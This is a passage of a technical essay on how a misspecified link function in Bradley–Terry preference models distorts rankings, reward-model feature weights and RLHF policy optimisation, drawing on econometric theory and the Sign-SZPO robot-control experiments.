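One published result seems to contradict the proof. In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) studied tables of win probabilities in which every pair meets, so the comparisons are balanced. They found that an average deviation from the Bradley–Terry model of order 1/√n, where n is the number of items, is enough to make the "BTL ranking" disagree with the ranking by average win rate, so the tolerable deviation shrinks as the list grows.

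The first step of the proof shows that a balanced maximum-likelihood fit never ranks items differently from their average win rates, whatever the data. Makur and Singh's ranking can differ because they use another estimator, a random walk over the items. At each step, the walk picks another item at random and moves to it with the probability that it beats the current one. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, these shares are proportional to the items' strengths and the walk agrees with the maximum-likelihood fit, but otherwise the two can disagree.

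Their counterexample is easier to follow with 100 items. Nearly all pairs are evenly matched. Item X loses 58% of its comparisons with each of fifty other items. Item Y loses 99.9% of its comparisons with eight of those fifty and is even with all the other items. If each is compared once with every other item, X wins 45.50 comparisons on average and Y wins 45.51, so Y has the higher average win rate. But the random walk puts X ahead by about 0.1%.

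The walk favours X because a win counts for more when the walker spends more time at the beaten item. The eight items that almost always beat Y gain a little from those wins, and X beats them 42% of the time.

The example shows that the two estimators can differ, but it gives little reason to distrust rankings in general. X and Y are nearly tied on both measures. The deviation of order 1/√n is also an average over the whole table, and only two items have unusual results. With 100 items, the table is within about 2 percentage points (root mean square) of a Bradley–Terry model in which every matchup is even, yet eight of Y's win rates are 50 points away from it. As n grows, Y's losses to its strongest opponents become certain, so the example falls outside the range of probabilities that Makur and Singh assume for the statistical test in the rest of their paper.

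That test still helps in judging the result. They prove that if people compare each pair k times, the smallest average deviation that any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk). For a fixed k, this limit shrinks at the same rate as the deviation in the counterexample as n grows. Estimators can therefore disagree on a table whose deviation is close to the smallest a test can detect.

On the same 100 items, a third estimator, least squares, puts X clearly ahead of Y, while maximum likelihood puts Y very slightly ahead. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* treats the average win rate, a random-walk score and a least-squares version of the Bradley–Terry scores as separate targets, and leaves the choice to the user. When all pairs count equally, an item's least-squares score is its average log-odds against the whole list. This is −0.16 for X and −0.53 for Y, because near-certain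 losses have very large negative log-odds.

None of this affects people who share one latent score per item and one rising symmetric link. A least-squares score is then an average of g(uᵢ − uⱼ) over all items j, and it rises with uᵢ. For the random walk, the walker must arrive at each item as often as it leaves. Writing πᵢ for the long-run share of item i, and again counting a meeting of each item with itself, this gives

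πᵢ = Σⱼ πⱼ F(uᵢ − uⱼ) / Σⱼ F(uⱼ − uᵢ).

As uᵢ rises, the numerator of this fraction grows and the denominator shrinks, so a better item always has a larger share. In the counterexample, any two of the fifty items are equally likely to beat each other, while Y has an even chance against 42 of them and almost no chance against the other eight. No set of latent scores with an increasing symmetric link could produce these results.

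## Reward models built on features: econometric results on a wrong link

The fits so far gave every item its own free score, whereas a reward model computes the score from properties of the answer. In the simplest version, item i has a list of measured *features* xᵢ, such as its length, number of factual errors and politeness, and its latent score is the weighted sum uᵢ = β·xᵢ, where β holds the true weights. The gap between items i and j is then Δ = β·z, where z = xᵢ − xⱼ. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing weights w so that σ(w·z) matches people's choices as closely as possible, which is a logistic regression on the feature differences z. In a neural reward model, the network usually turns an answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer again takes a weighted sum.

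Economists use such regressions to explain why people choose one product or means of transport over another, and they have long worried about how a wrong link affects the weights. Their main result is that if the features meet a certain condition, a wrong link only multiplies every weight by the same positive constant.

### One constant for all the weights

The condition concerns the pairs that share a given true gap Δ. Their average feature difference must be proportional to Δ:

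E[z | β·z = Δ] = vΔ, with the same list of numbers v for every Δ.

Pairs with a gap of 2 must therefore differ, on average, twice as much in every feature as pairs with a gap of 1. Feature differences meet this condition for any true weights if their joint distribution is normal or otherwise *elliptical*, meaning that its lines of equal probability are ellipses of the same shape around a common centre.

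David Brillinger proved the first version in 1977 and 1982, for least-squares regression with normal features. Paul Ruud proved one for maximum likelihood in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation Despite Misspecification* (1983) and returned to the subject in *Consistent estimation of limited dependent variable models despite misspecification of distribution* (1986). *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) gives the most general version, which allows any true link function and any convex fitting loss with a proper minimum.

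The proof takes a few lines, and Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a compact version. Let y be 1 if the first item wins and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss for a predicted gap m is L(m, y) = log(1 + eᵐ) − ym, which is a convex function of m. Take any weights w and look only at the pairs with a true gap of Δ. People choose between the items of all these pairs with the same probabilities, because their choices depend only on the gap. The predicted gap w·z varies from pair to pair, and by the condition its average is (w·v)Δ. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

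E[L(w·z, y) | Δ] ≥ E[L((w·v)Δ, y) | Δ].

The right-hand side is the loss of a model with weights (w·v)β, so for any weights w, some multiple of β does at least as well. Since the logistic loss has only one minimum as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, the best-fitting weights are cβ for some constant c.

At c = 0, the model predicts 50% for every pair. If a coin toss decides which item comes first, the gaps average zero, and the slope of the loss at c = 0 is −E[ΔF(Δ)]. When F rises with the gap, this slope is negative, so raising c lowers the loss and the fitted c is positive. This step requires an increasing link. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk (2016), in *Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression*, tried a link that oscillates at small gaps and got a constant of −0.18, which reverses the sign of every weight.

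The proof does not assume that F is symmetric, so it covers careless answers, the Cauchy link, pooled annotators of unequal precision and, if the order is random, a link that favours the first item. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (Chang, 2014) gives an explicit formula for the constant when the features are normal, but only for symmetric links, which excludes the complementary log-log curve.

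The theorem requires everyone to share the same weights β. Suppose annotators disagree about a feature as the students did about the Pell Grant, with a weight of −1 for 80% of them and 10 for the rest. Suppose also that the feature difference is standard normal and each person's choices are probit. An annotator with weight b contributes to the fit in proportion to b/√(1 + b²), which is always between −1 and 1. The average weight is 1.2, but the average contribution is −0.37, so the fitted weight is negative.

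### The size of the constant

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to c is zero, which gives

E[ΔF(Δ)] = E[Δσ(cΔ)].

If the gaps are standard normal and choices are probit, integration by parts turns the left side into the average height of the normal density, 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, and the right side into c times the average slope of the logistic curve at the points cΔ. At c = 1.70 that slope averages 0.166 and the product is 0.282, so every fitted weight is about 1.70 times the true one.

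The constant depends on how widely the gaps spread. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk calculated it for several sets of weights on independent standard normal features, and their results are easiest to read against the standard deviation of the gap:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Constant, probit choices | Constant, Cauchy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 0.58 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| 0.86 | 1.68 | 1.05 |
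| 1.73 | 1.75 | 0.87 |

For probit choices, the constant runs from 1.60 when all the gaps are tiny to 1.81 when most are huge, the same two factors found by matching the slopes and the variances of the two curves. For Cauchy choices, it falls as the gaps widen, because upsets at large gaps pull all the weights down together. Two reward models trained on the same people's choices can therefore have different scales if one was trained on closer pairs than the other, so their raw scores are not comparable.

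Within one model, though, the gaps are correct up to scale, which free item scores don't guarantee. With normal features, standard normal gaps and probit choices, items 1 and 3 units ahead of a baseline get fitted scores of 1.70 and 5.10, in the correct ratio of 1 to 3. In the earlier probit example, free scores put the risky policy above the steady one, but here the better, steady policy averages 1.70 and the risky one 1.53. The fitted probabilities of lopsided pairs are slightly wrong, and a weighted sum isn't flexible enough to correct them. That inflexibility helps when comparing policies by their average scores.

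Free item scores are a feature model with one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, and they fail the condition. Suppose three items have scores of 0, 1 and 3. The only pair with a gap of 1 is the first and second items, and the only pair with a gap of 3 is the first and third. The condition requires the average feature difference at a gap of 3 to be three times the one at a gap of 1, but only the difference at a gap of 3 involves the third item. This is why balanced comparisons of free scores guarantee only the ranking.

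### A reversal of feature weights

Ruud wrote in 1983 that his result rests on an assumption "too restrictive to be generally applicable" (quoted in Cramer 2005, *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*). When that assumption fails, using the wrong link can change the estimated coefficients by more than a common scale factor.

Suppose a reward has two features with true weights of 1.2 and 1, and choices follow a probit model. In half the comparisons, the two answers differ only in the first feature, by 0.5. In the other half, they differ only in the second, by 3.

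| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1.2 | 1 |
| Difference between the answers | 0.5 | 3 |
| True gap | 0.6 | 3 |
| Share choosing the better answer | 72.6% | 99.87% |
| Log-odds | 0.97 | 6.61 |
| Fitted weight (log-odds ÷ difference) | 1.95 | 2.20 |

The fitted model gives the less important feature the larger weight. More data will not fix this, and inspecting the loss will not reveal it, because the model predicts both kinds of comparison exactly. The error appears only when the features trade off. If one answer is a unit better on the first feature and a unit worse on the second, its latent score is 0.2 higher and 57.9% of people prefer it, but the fitted model predicts 43.6%.

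When human choices follow a probit link, the logistic model overestimates large reward gaps. All the evidence about the second feature comes from large gaps, so that feature looks too important relative to the first. When choices follow a Cauchy link, the model underestimates large gaps. The fitted weights are then 1.43 and 0.72, and the first feature looks twice as important as the second when it is only 1.2 times as important.

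The fitted weights have the wrong ratio because small gaps come from the first feature and large gaps from the second, so the average feature difference changes direction as the gap grows. Unequal ranges alone would not cause this error. If both features varied in every comparison, independently and normally, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3, the fitted weights would have exactly the right ratio of 1.2.

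The experimenter can also correct most of the error by asking people to trade one feature against the other directly. If a third of the comparisons set a unit of one feature against a unit of the other, and the rest are split between the two original kinds, the fitted weights become 2.12 and 1.83. Their order is right again, and their ratio is 1.16.

The choice of comparisons thus affects the fitted weights, just as it affected the free scores. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, calls the best-fitting weights "least false", and *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) notes that they can change with the distribution of the features.

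Correlated features can cause an error worse than a reversal, in which the fit gives no weight to the only feature people care about and full weight to one they ignore. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk construct an example that carries over directly to paired comparisons. People care only about the first feature, with a weight of 1. In some pairs the answers differ by 1 in both features, and in the others they differ by 7 in the first and 5 in the second. The link follows the logistic curve up to a gap of 1 and then flattens, so that a gap of 7 produces log-odds of only 5. The fitted weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1 and 7w₁ + 5w₂ = 5, which gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

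### Almost elliptical features

Real data never meet the condition exactly, so the practical question is how far off the weights are when it almost holds. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, answered it for least squares, where the analyst regresses the 0-or-1 outcome on the features with a straight line. Their bound limits the angle α between the true and the fitted weights:

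sin²α ≤ [ν/(1 − ν)] · [(1 − R²)/R²].

The angle α is defined so that cos²α is the squared correlation between the true gaps and the fitted ones. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that the regression explains, and ν measures how badly the condition fails. If the condition holds, any combination of features that is uncorrelated with the true gap has the same average at every gap. If it fails, that average can vary with the gap, and ν is the largest share of any such combination's variance that this variation accounts for. When ν is zero, the angle is zero, as in the theorem.

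Human choices are noisy, so R² is low and the bound is loose. For standard normal gaps and probit choices, R² is 1/π, or 0.32. Duan and Li consider two features distributed uniformly over a square, with true weights of 1 and 1/3, for which ν is 2/27. At an R² of 0.3, the angle can be as large as 25.6 degrees if the link can have any shape. If the link must be increasing, the angle never exceeds 12.5 degrees.

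We can work out the worst increasing link from their construction. It describes people who do not notice gaps smaller than 2/3 and whose choice rate rises linearly beyond that. The regression then gives the second feature 0.6 times the weight of the first, although the true ratio is one third. The correlation between true and fitted gaps is still 0.976, so a developer who checked only that correlation would probably be satisfied.

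Duan and Li compare the largest possible bias with ordinary sampling error. With p features, the two are about equal when the number of comparisons is (p − 1)(1 − ν)/ν. In the square example that is 12.5 comparisons, so nearly any real data set would be large enough for the bias to matter. The threshold rises with the number of features. For 4,000 features and 160,000 comparisons (roughly the size of HH-RLHF), the worst-case bias exceeds the sampling error only if ν is above about 2.4%. This calculation is for least squares with fixed features, and Duan and Li do not extend the bound to logistic fits. Kubkowski and Mielniczuk show that least squares and logistic fits give proportional weights when the condition holds, but the two methods can differ when it fails.

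The size of the error also depends on the true weights. Park and Weisberg simulated 40 subjects with four responses each, using a quadratic true link and a straight-line fit, and measured the angle between the true and fitted weights. With normal features the angle was small. With two independent exponential features, which are strongly skewed, it was about as small when the true weights were 1 and 1, but it averaged 26 degrees when they were 1 and −1. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy the condition because the two features are interchangeable, so each is on average half of any given total. Weights of 1 and −1 are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

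Paired comparisons would do better than that simulation suggests. If both answers come from the same population, the difference between their values on an exponential feature is symmetric about zero. Weights of 1 and −1 then satisfy the condition just as weights of 1 and 1 do, though weights of 1 and 1/3 generally do not.

### Robust standard errors and the wrong target

Analysts who suspect that their model is wrong often switch to *robust* (Huber–White) standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty of a weight from the observed scatter of the data instead of the model's own formula. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, argues that there is little reason to use them for choice models. They correctly measure how far an estimate is likely to be from the value to which the fit converges, but under a wrong model that value is usually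 not the true weight.

He derives necessary and sufficient conditions under which the maximum-likelihood fit of a possibly wrong choice model converges to the true weights. For a logistic fit to feature differences, the corresponding requirement for weights that are right up to scale follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Some single constant c has to satisfy

E[z(F(β·z) − σ(cβ·z))] = 0

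for every feature at once. In other words, the errors in the predicted probabilities must be unrelated to each feature difference. Elliptical features reduce these equations to one equation for c, which always has a solution. In the reversal example, the first feature needs c = 1.62 and the second needs c = 2.20, so no constant works.

In Guggisberg's simulations, the robust errors helped little. In one set, people chose between two alternatives based on two features with true weights of −2 and 1, and the fitted model left out their random tastes for particular alternatives. With 1,000 people and the strongest random tastes, the best-fitting weights were −1.17 and 0.67. The 80% confidence intervals for the first weight never contained −2, with either ordinary or robust errors. They contained −1.17 in 92% of simulated data sets with ordinary errors and 89% with robust ones. The wrong model's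 choice probabilities were still closer to the truth than the correct model's, with a root-mean-square error of 0.021 against 0.055, presumably because the correct model is harder to estimate.

The ratio of the weights can also change. In another set, the amount of noise varied from person to person. With 500 people and the largest variation, the best-fitting weights were −0.80 and 0.75, so the two features looked almost equally important, although one actually mattered twice as much as the other.

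The fit can still recover the sign of each weight under conditions that Guggisberg describes as easily satisfied, so an analyst can test whether a feature matters and in which direction. When he set one true weight to zero, tests at the 20% level using the wrong models found an effect in 10% to 24% of data sets. Li and Duan had similarly concluded that, for elliptically distributed features, tests of whether a weight is zero or two weights are equal remain valid under a wrong link if the test statistic is rescaled. The example in which an irrelevant feature gets all the weight must fall outside Guggisberg's conditions.

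Cramer's simulations gave more encouraging results. He generated samples of 3,000 choices from two independent normal features with true weights of 1, and replaced the logistic noise with other kinds of the same variance. The fitted weight averaged 0.96 with normal noise, 0.84 with noise that took only two values, and 1.03 with heavy-tailed noise. The average effect of a feature on the choice probability stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 throughout, and Cramer concluded that the substantive results of such analyses are quite robust. But because his features were normal, the theorem guaranteed that their weights would keep the right proportions, so the simulations could not have produced a reversal.

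Omitted features are a separate problem, which normally distributed features do not solve. When Cramer dropped one of his two features, the other's weight fell from 1.00 to 0.66, because the missing feature acted as extra noise, which changes only the scale. If the missing feature is correlated with the others, Kubkowski and Mielniczuk show that the fitted weights are proportional to the true weights plus the part of the missing feature's effect that the others can predict. Suppose features A and B are uncorrelated and the model omits a third feature, which has a correlation of 0.5 with A and none with B. If all three have equal variance and a true weight of 1, the fitted model gives A 1.5 times the weight of B.

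In an extreme case from Chang's simulations, three features had a weight of 1, a fourth had a weight of −1.5, and each pair had a correlation of 0.5. When each feature was fitted alone, the fourth got a weight of about zero because the other three features' influence cancelled its own. The procedure found all four features in at most 1% of runs, even with 500 observations. This would also have happened with the correct link.

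### Does the condition hold for neural features?

One good argument that the condition might hold is a theorem, cited by Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, that as the number of features grows, the condition holds approximately for most directions in which the true weights could point. The last layer of a reward model may have thousands of features, so the condition would probably hold approximately for a randomly chosen set of weights. But Kubkowski and Mielniczuk add that the theorem does not guarantee this for any specific set of weights, and the weights that describe people's preferences are not random. Training a language model probably also arranges its internal features around the distinctions that matter most to people.

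Some of those distinctions are close to yes-or-no. An answer to a dangerous request either refuses or complies, while answers to an ordinary question may differ slightly in accuracy or tone. If annotators care a lot about refusal, nearly all the large gaps come from pairs in which only one answer refuses, and the small gaps come from other pairs. This pattern causes the reversal. The fit would give refusal too much weight relative to accuracy if choices are probit, and too little if they are careless or heavy-tailed.

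Features that are curved functions of one another also violate the condition. Suppose the true reward is a single standard normal feature with weight 1, and the model can also use the cube of that feature. For two random answers that differ by d in the feature, the average difference in the cubes is d(6 + d²)/4. This is 1.75 at a gap of 1 and 11.25 at a gap of 3, so tripling the gap multiplies the average difference by more than six. A neural network can compute many such functions. When the link is wrong, using them can improve the fit, because bending the scores can bring the predicted probabilities closer to the observed ones.

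The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed. This holds when developers train only the last layer of a reward model, but most reward-model training adjusts the whole network. The features then change to reduce the logistic loss, and the model moves part of the way from a weighted sum of fixed features towards free item scores. The econometric results do not cover how far it moves, which depends on the size of the network, the amount of data and the regularisation.

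All the evidence above comes from theory or simulated features, not from the features of a neural network. A developer could check the condition directly. Duan and Li suggest estimating the true direction first, then regressing each feature on the estimated gap with a method that allows curves, and computing ν from the result. In paired data, the first curve to look for is cubic, because reversing the order of a pair flips the sign of the gap and of every feature difference, which rules out a quadratic curve.

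A simpler check is to split the comparisons by the size of the fitted gap, preferably estimated on separate data, and refit the weights on each part. If the link is correct and the features capture the reward, the two sets of weights should match apart from sampling error. If the link is wrong but the condition holds, they should differ only by a common factor. For probit choices and standard normal gaps, the fitted weights would be about 1.63 times the true weights among pairs with gaps below 1 and about 1.75 times among the rest. If the ratios between weights differ across the two parts, the wrong link may be distorting the relative importance of the features, although an omitted feature can also cause this.

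## Optimising the fitted reward: robot-control experiments with a mismatched link

A distorted reward does no harm in uses that need only the order of the scores, but many uses also depend on the gaps.

### Which uses need the gaps

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the answers are ranked. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. Replacing each score u with g(u), or any other increasing function of u, doesn't change which answer the user sees. It also doesn't change which answers a developer keeps when using the top quarter of a model's answers to each prompt as training data.

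Reinforcement learning on a single prompt would also need only the ranking of answers if it ran to completion without regularisation, because the best policy would always give the top answer. But a robot's action, or a chatbot's opening reply in a long conversation, can lead to several outcomes, and a policy's value is its average reward over them. One network also has to answer every prompt, so training may trade a gain on one prompt for a loss on another. Both the average and the trade-off depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

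Gaps also matter when training includes a penalty for leaving the starting policy, as RLHF usually does. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀, and the best policy gives answer y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Training therefore changes the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(gap/β). Suppose the starting policy gives answers with latent scores of 0, 1 and 3 equally often. With β = 1, training on the latent scores raises the best answer's share to 84%. Suppose instead that people compared each answer only with the one at 0, and that the developer trains on the fitted scores, with β rescaled so that the odds between the two lower answers match those from training on the latent scores. The best answer's share becomes 93% if choices were probit and 66% if they followed a Cauchy curve. All three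 policies put the answers in the right order, but they move different distances from the starting policy.

A related theorem relies on the logistic link for the same reason. *Entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Its best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ is the weight on randomness. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that training directly on comparisons recovers this policy if people choose between actions by the Bradley–Terry model with Q as the latent score. The log-odds between two actions are then proportional to their gap in Q in both the policy and people's choices. Under another link, people's log-odds would be a curved function of that gap, so they would no longer be proportional to the policy's.

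### Policies in the wrong order

Suppose again that people compare every answer only with a baseline answer at 0, so that each fitted score is g(u). These scores rank the answers correctly, but their averages can rank two policies in the wrong order.

| Choices follow | Policy's latent scores | Latent average | Fitted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy curve | Always 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Cauchy curve | 0 or 5, equally often | 2.5 | 1.35 |
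| Probit curve | Always 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.85 |
| Probit curve | 0 or 3, equally often | 1.5 | 3.30 |

An optimiser using the fitted scores would wrongly choose the steady policy under the Cauchy curve and the risky one under the probit curve.

Every link that is not logistic allows such a reversal. Suppose one policy always scores a, and another scores b with probability q and 0 otherwise, where b is larger than a. The risky policy has the higher latent average if q is above a/b, and the higher fitted average if q is above g(a)/g(b). If q is between these two thresholds, the policy with the lower latent average has the higher fitted average. In the Cauchy example, a/b is 40% and g(a)/g(b) is 65%. In the probit example, they are 53% and 43%. The two thresholds are equal for every a and b only if g is a straight line.

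Best-of-n sampling works correctly even here. If a developer draws two answers from the risky Cauchy policy and keeps the one with the higher fitted score, they get the answer at 5 three quarters of the time, for an average of 3.75. But a developer who chooses which policy to sample from by average fitted score would pick the steady one, which always scores 2.

These reversals depend on the comparison schedule as well as the link. If people also compare the better two answers with each other, as often as they compare each with the baseline, the fitted scores for the Cauchy example become 0, 1.53 and 3.40, and the risky policy correctly wins with an average of 1.70 against 1.53. The scores for the probit example become 0, 2.91 and 5.39, and the steady policy correctly wins with 2.91 against 2.69.

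### When comparisons cannot settle the matter

Even complete comparisons may not determine the best policy if the link is unknown. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that this can happen with only two candidate links. For example, suppose people prefer the middle of three answers to the bottom one 70% of the time, the top to the middle 80%, and the top to the bottom 90%. The latent scores could be 0, 1 and 3, with a link that gives these rates at gaps of 1, 2 and 3. They could also be 0, 1.4 and 3, with a link that gives the same rates at gaps of 1.4, 1.6 and 3.

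A policy that gives the top answer 40% of the time and the bottom one otherwise averages 1.2 in both cases. It is better than always giving the middle answer if that answer is worth 1, and worse if it is worth 1.4. More votes on these three answers would not show which value is right, although comparisons with further answers in between would narrow down the link.

Wang and colleagues also prove that when people never make mistakes, it may be impossible to determine the best policy from their choices. Such choices, like the noise-free Atari labels, show only the order of the items.

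When the link is known and slopes upwards everywhere, the same paper shows how to turn comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The method records one run of a random policy as a fixed baseline. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new run, and the reward functions still consistent with the data give different values for it, people compare the run with the baseline many times. The method then finds the difference in reward between the two runs that would produce the observed win rate under the known link.

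If the developer assumes a logistic link and the true link is different, every gap measured this way is g of the latent gap, so the method uses the schedule that produced the reversals in the table. Even with the right link, the method can require many repeated comparisons, because the number in the guarantee grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link over the range of possible gaps. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at zero and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so covering gaps up to 5 multiplies 1/α² by about 1,400.

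### An update that uses only the sign

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the link by not estimating gaps. It trains a policy directly from comparisons of *trajectories*, which are complete runs of the policy. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward.

In each update, the method draws a random direction v and forms a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where θ is the current policy's parameters and μ is a small distance. Both policies run, and judges say which run they prefer. If most prefer the second policy's run, the method adds a fixed multiple of v to θ, and otherwise it subtracts the same multiple.

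This works because, for small μ, the difference between the two policies' average returns is approximately μ times the inner product of v and the gradient of the average return. The sign of the difference shows whether a small step along v raises or lowers the average return. A single signed direction is a poor estimate of the gradient's direction, but the average of many signed directions points along the gradient. The judges' link affects how often the majority is right, but the update doesn't use it.

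Zhang and Ying prove that the expected size of the gradient falls to at most

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^¼) + √ε ),

up to constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of parameters, H the length of a run, T the number of updates, N the number of votes per update and F′(0) the slope of the link at zero. The proof assumes that the link is symmetric, increasing and smooth, with a positive slope at zero, and that the average return changes smoothly with the parameters. It guarantees that the method approaches a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best policy.

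More updates shrink the first term and more votes shrink the second. The third term, ε, is the difference in average return below which judges may fail to favour the better of two policies. Neither more updates nor more votes reduce it. Showing judges larger batches of runs reduces it, since ε is at most of order H/√D for batches of D runs, but people may struggle to judge the average quality of a large batch.

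### The HalfCheetah and Hopper experiments

Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They simulated 101 judges, who all used the same formula to compare the true returns of two runs. In one condition, the formula was logistic. In the other, the probability of preferring a run rose linearly with the difference in returns, between limits of 0 and 1.

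Three of the five methods assumed a logistic link throughout:

- *Online DPO* trains the policy directly on comparisons, with a loss derived from the logistic link.
- *RM+PPO* trains a reward model first and then optimises it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
- *ZPG* changes the policy's parameters at random, as Sign-SZPO does, but uses the logistic curve to turn the share of judges into an estimated gap, and takes larger steps for larger gaps.

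The *evolution strategy* (ES) makes no assumption about the link. It changes the policy at random and keeps whichever version the judges prefer. All five methods started from a policy trained to copy 30 expert runs. The table shows final returns averaged over 50 random seeds, with confidence intervals.

| Method | Assumes logistic link | HalfCheetah, logistic judges | HalfCheetah, linear judges | Hopper, logistic judges | Hopper, linear judges |
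|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Yes | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
| RM+PPO | Yes | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |
| ES | No | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| ZPG | Yes | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Sign-SZPO | No | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |

ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when the judges switched to a linear link, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying conclude that a mismatched link can materially affect performance. The linear link does distort a logistic fit. On HalfCheetah, a difference of 250 points gives log-odds of 0.51 and a difference of 900 gives 2.94, so a gap 3.6 times as large looks 5.8 times as large. At 1,000 points the log-odds become infinite. The log-odds curve bends upwards more sharply than it does for probit choices.

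The experiment gives the least evidence about RM+PPO, the method closest to ordinary RLHF, which trains a reward model and then optimises it. Even when the judges were logistic, RM+PPO raised the learned reward while the true return fell below that of the starting policy. Half of its runs went into training the reward model, and they all came from the starting policy, so the reward model was trained on little of the behaviour that policy training later produced. Returns were so low in both conditions that a wrong link could not reduce them much further.

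ES assumes no link, so a wrong link can't explain its 415-point drop on Hopper, the largest in the table. Switching from logistic to linear judges also changed the amount of noise as well as the shape of the link, because the linear judges were noisier for close comparisons. On HalfCheetah, their probability curve had a slope of 0.0005 per point of return at zero difference, against 0.00075 for the logistic judges. If one run is better than another by 100 points, a majority of 101 logistic judges prefers it about 93% of the time, against 84% for 101 linear judges. On Hopper, the linear slope was 0.0002 and the logistic one 0.00025.

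The most useful comparison is between ZPG and Sign-SZPO, since both try the same kind of random changes and differ mainly in whether they use the link. On HalfCheetah, ZPG was 145 points ahead of Sign-SZPO with logistic judges and 196 behind with linear ones, a swing of 341 points. If the four confidence intervals are independent, the margin of error on that swing is about 167. On Hopper the swing was 199 points, with a margin of about 186. So the wrong link probably hurt ZPG's performance, although the Hopper result is borderline.

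Even then, ZPG performed far better than the other methods that assumed a link. With the wrong link, ZPG gets the size of the gap wrong but its sign right, so it still moves uphill, with steps of the wrong length. Zhang and Ying argue that with a low enough learning rate it could reach the same solution as Sign-SZPO. A lower learning rate does not help when the error is in a reward model, because the method is then seeking a different policy.

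In a smaller experiment on a five-by-five grid, about half of the squares carried a random reward, and moves often went astray. The reward-model method (RM+PPO) learned reasonably well with logistic judges. With linear judges, RM+PPO and DPO ended with much lower returns, online DPO also ended below Sign-SZPO, and ZPG matched Sign-SZPO's final return approximately but took longer. This is the best evidence in the paper that a mismatch hurts a learned reward, but the change of judges was drastic. The linear curve had a slope of 0.02 at zero and the logistic curve 0.25, so a logistic fit would shrink small reward gaps to 8% of their former size. An unchanged penalty for leaving the starting policy would then weigh 12.5 times as much against the reward. The change of scale and extra noise could therefore explain much of the drop.

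### The preferred policy may not be the better one

Using only signs removes the need for a link but introduces a different problem. Zhang and Ying give an example with two policies. The first always earns a return of 1. The second earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise gambles, earning 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. The gamble averages 1, so the second policy is always better, with an average return of 1 + ε.

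A judge who always picks the run with the higher return picks the second policy's run with probability 0.2 + 0.8ε, which is below one half when ε is below 0.375. With ε = 0.2, the second policy has an average return of 1.2, but this judge picks its run only 36% of the time. The sign-only update would therefore move towards the worse policy, and more votes would make this more certain. Batches help in this case. If the judge compares the average returns of ten runs from each policy and splits ties evenly, the better policy wins 60% of the time.

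The problem remains even if people choose exactly by the Bradley–Terry model, because the better policy still wins less than half of its comparisons until ε exceeds 0.277. A logistic reward model trained on comparisons of individual runs would recover the returns of 0, 1, 2 and 5 up to scale and rank the two policies correctly. So the sign-only method is robust to the shape of the link but can favour the worse of two policies, while the reward model compares average returns correctly only if its link is right.

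Only a link that is a straight line over the whole range of gaps guarantees that the preferred policy has the higher average return, because the average of the link's values then equals its value at the average gap. This is the additivity condition again, applied to probabilities instead of log-odds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) define a *preference margin* as the probability of preferring one outcome to another, minus one half. They show that maximising the average margin against every rival policy is the same as maximising average reward when the margin equals a difference in rewards, which requires margins to add along a chain. Logistic margins do not add, since a gap of 1 gives a margin of 0.231 but a gap of 2 gives 0.381 instead of 0.462.

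Colaço Carr and colleagues don't treat this as a defect, because they take people's preferences as the goal and some preferences don't come from latent scores. Someone who compares robots on position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, and such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. But if people do share latent scores and the developer wants a high average score, the policy that wins most comparisons is the wrong target.

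### How far a small error in the model can spread

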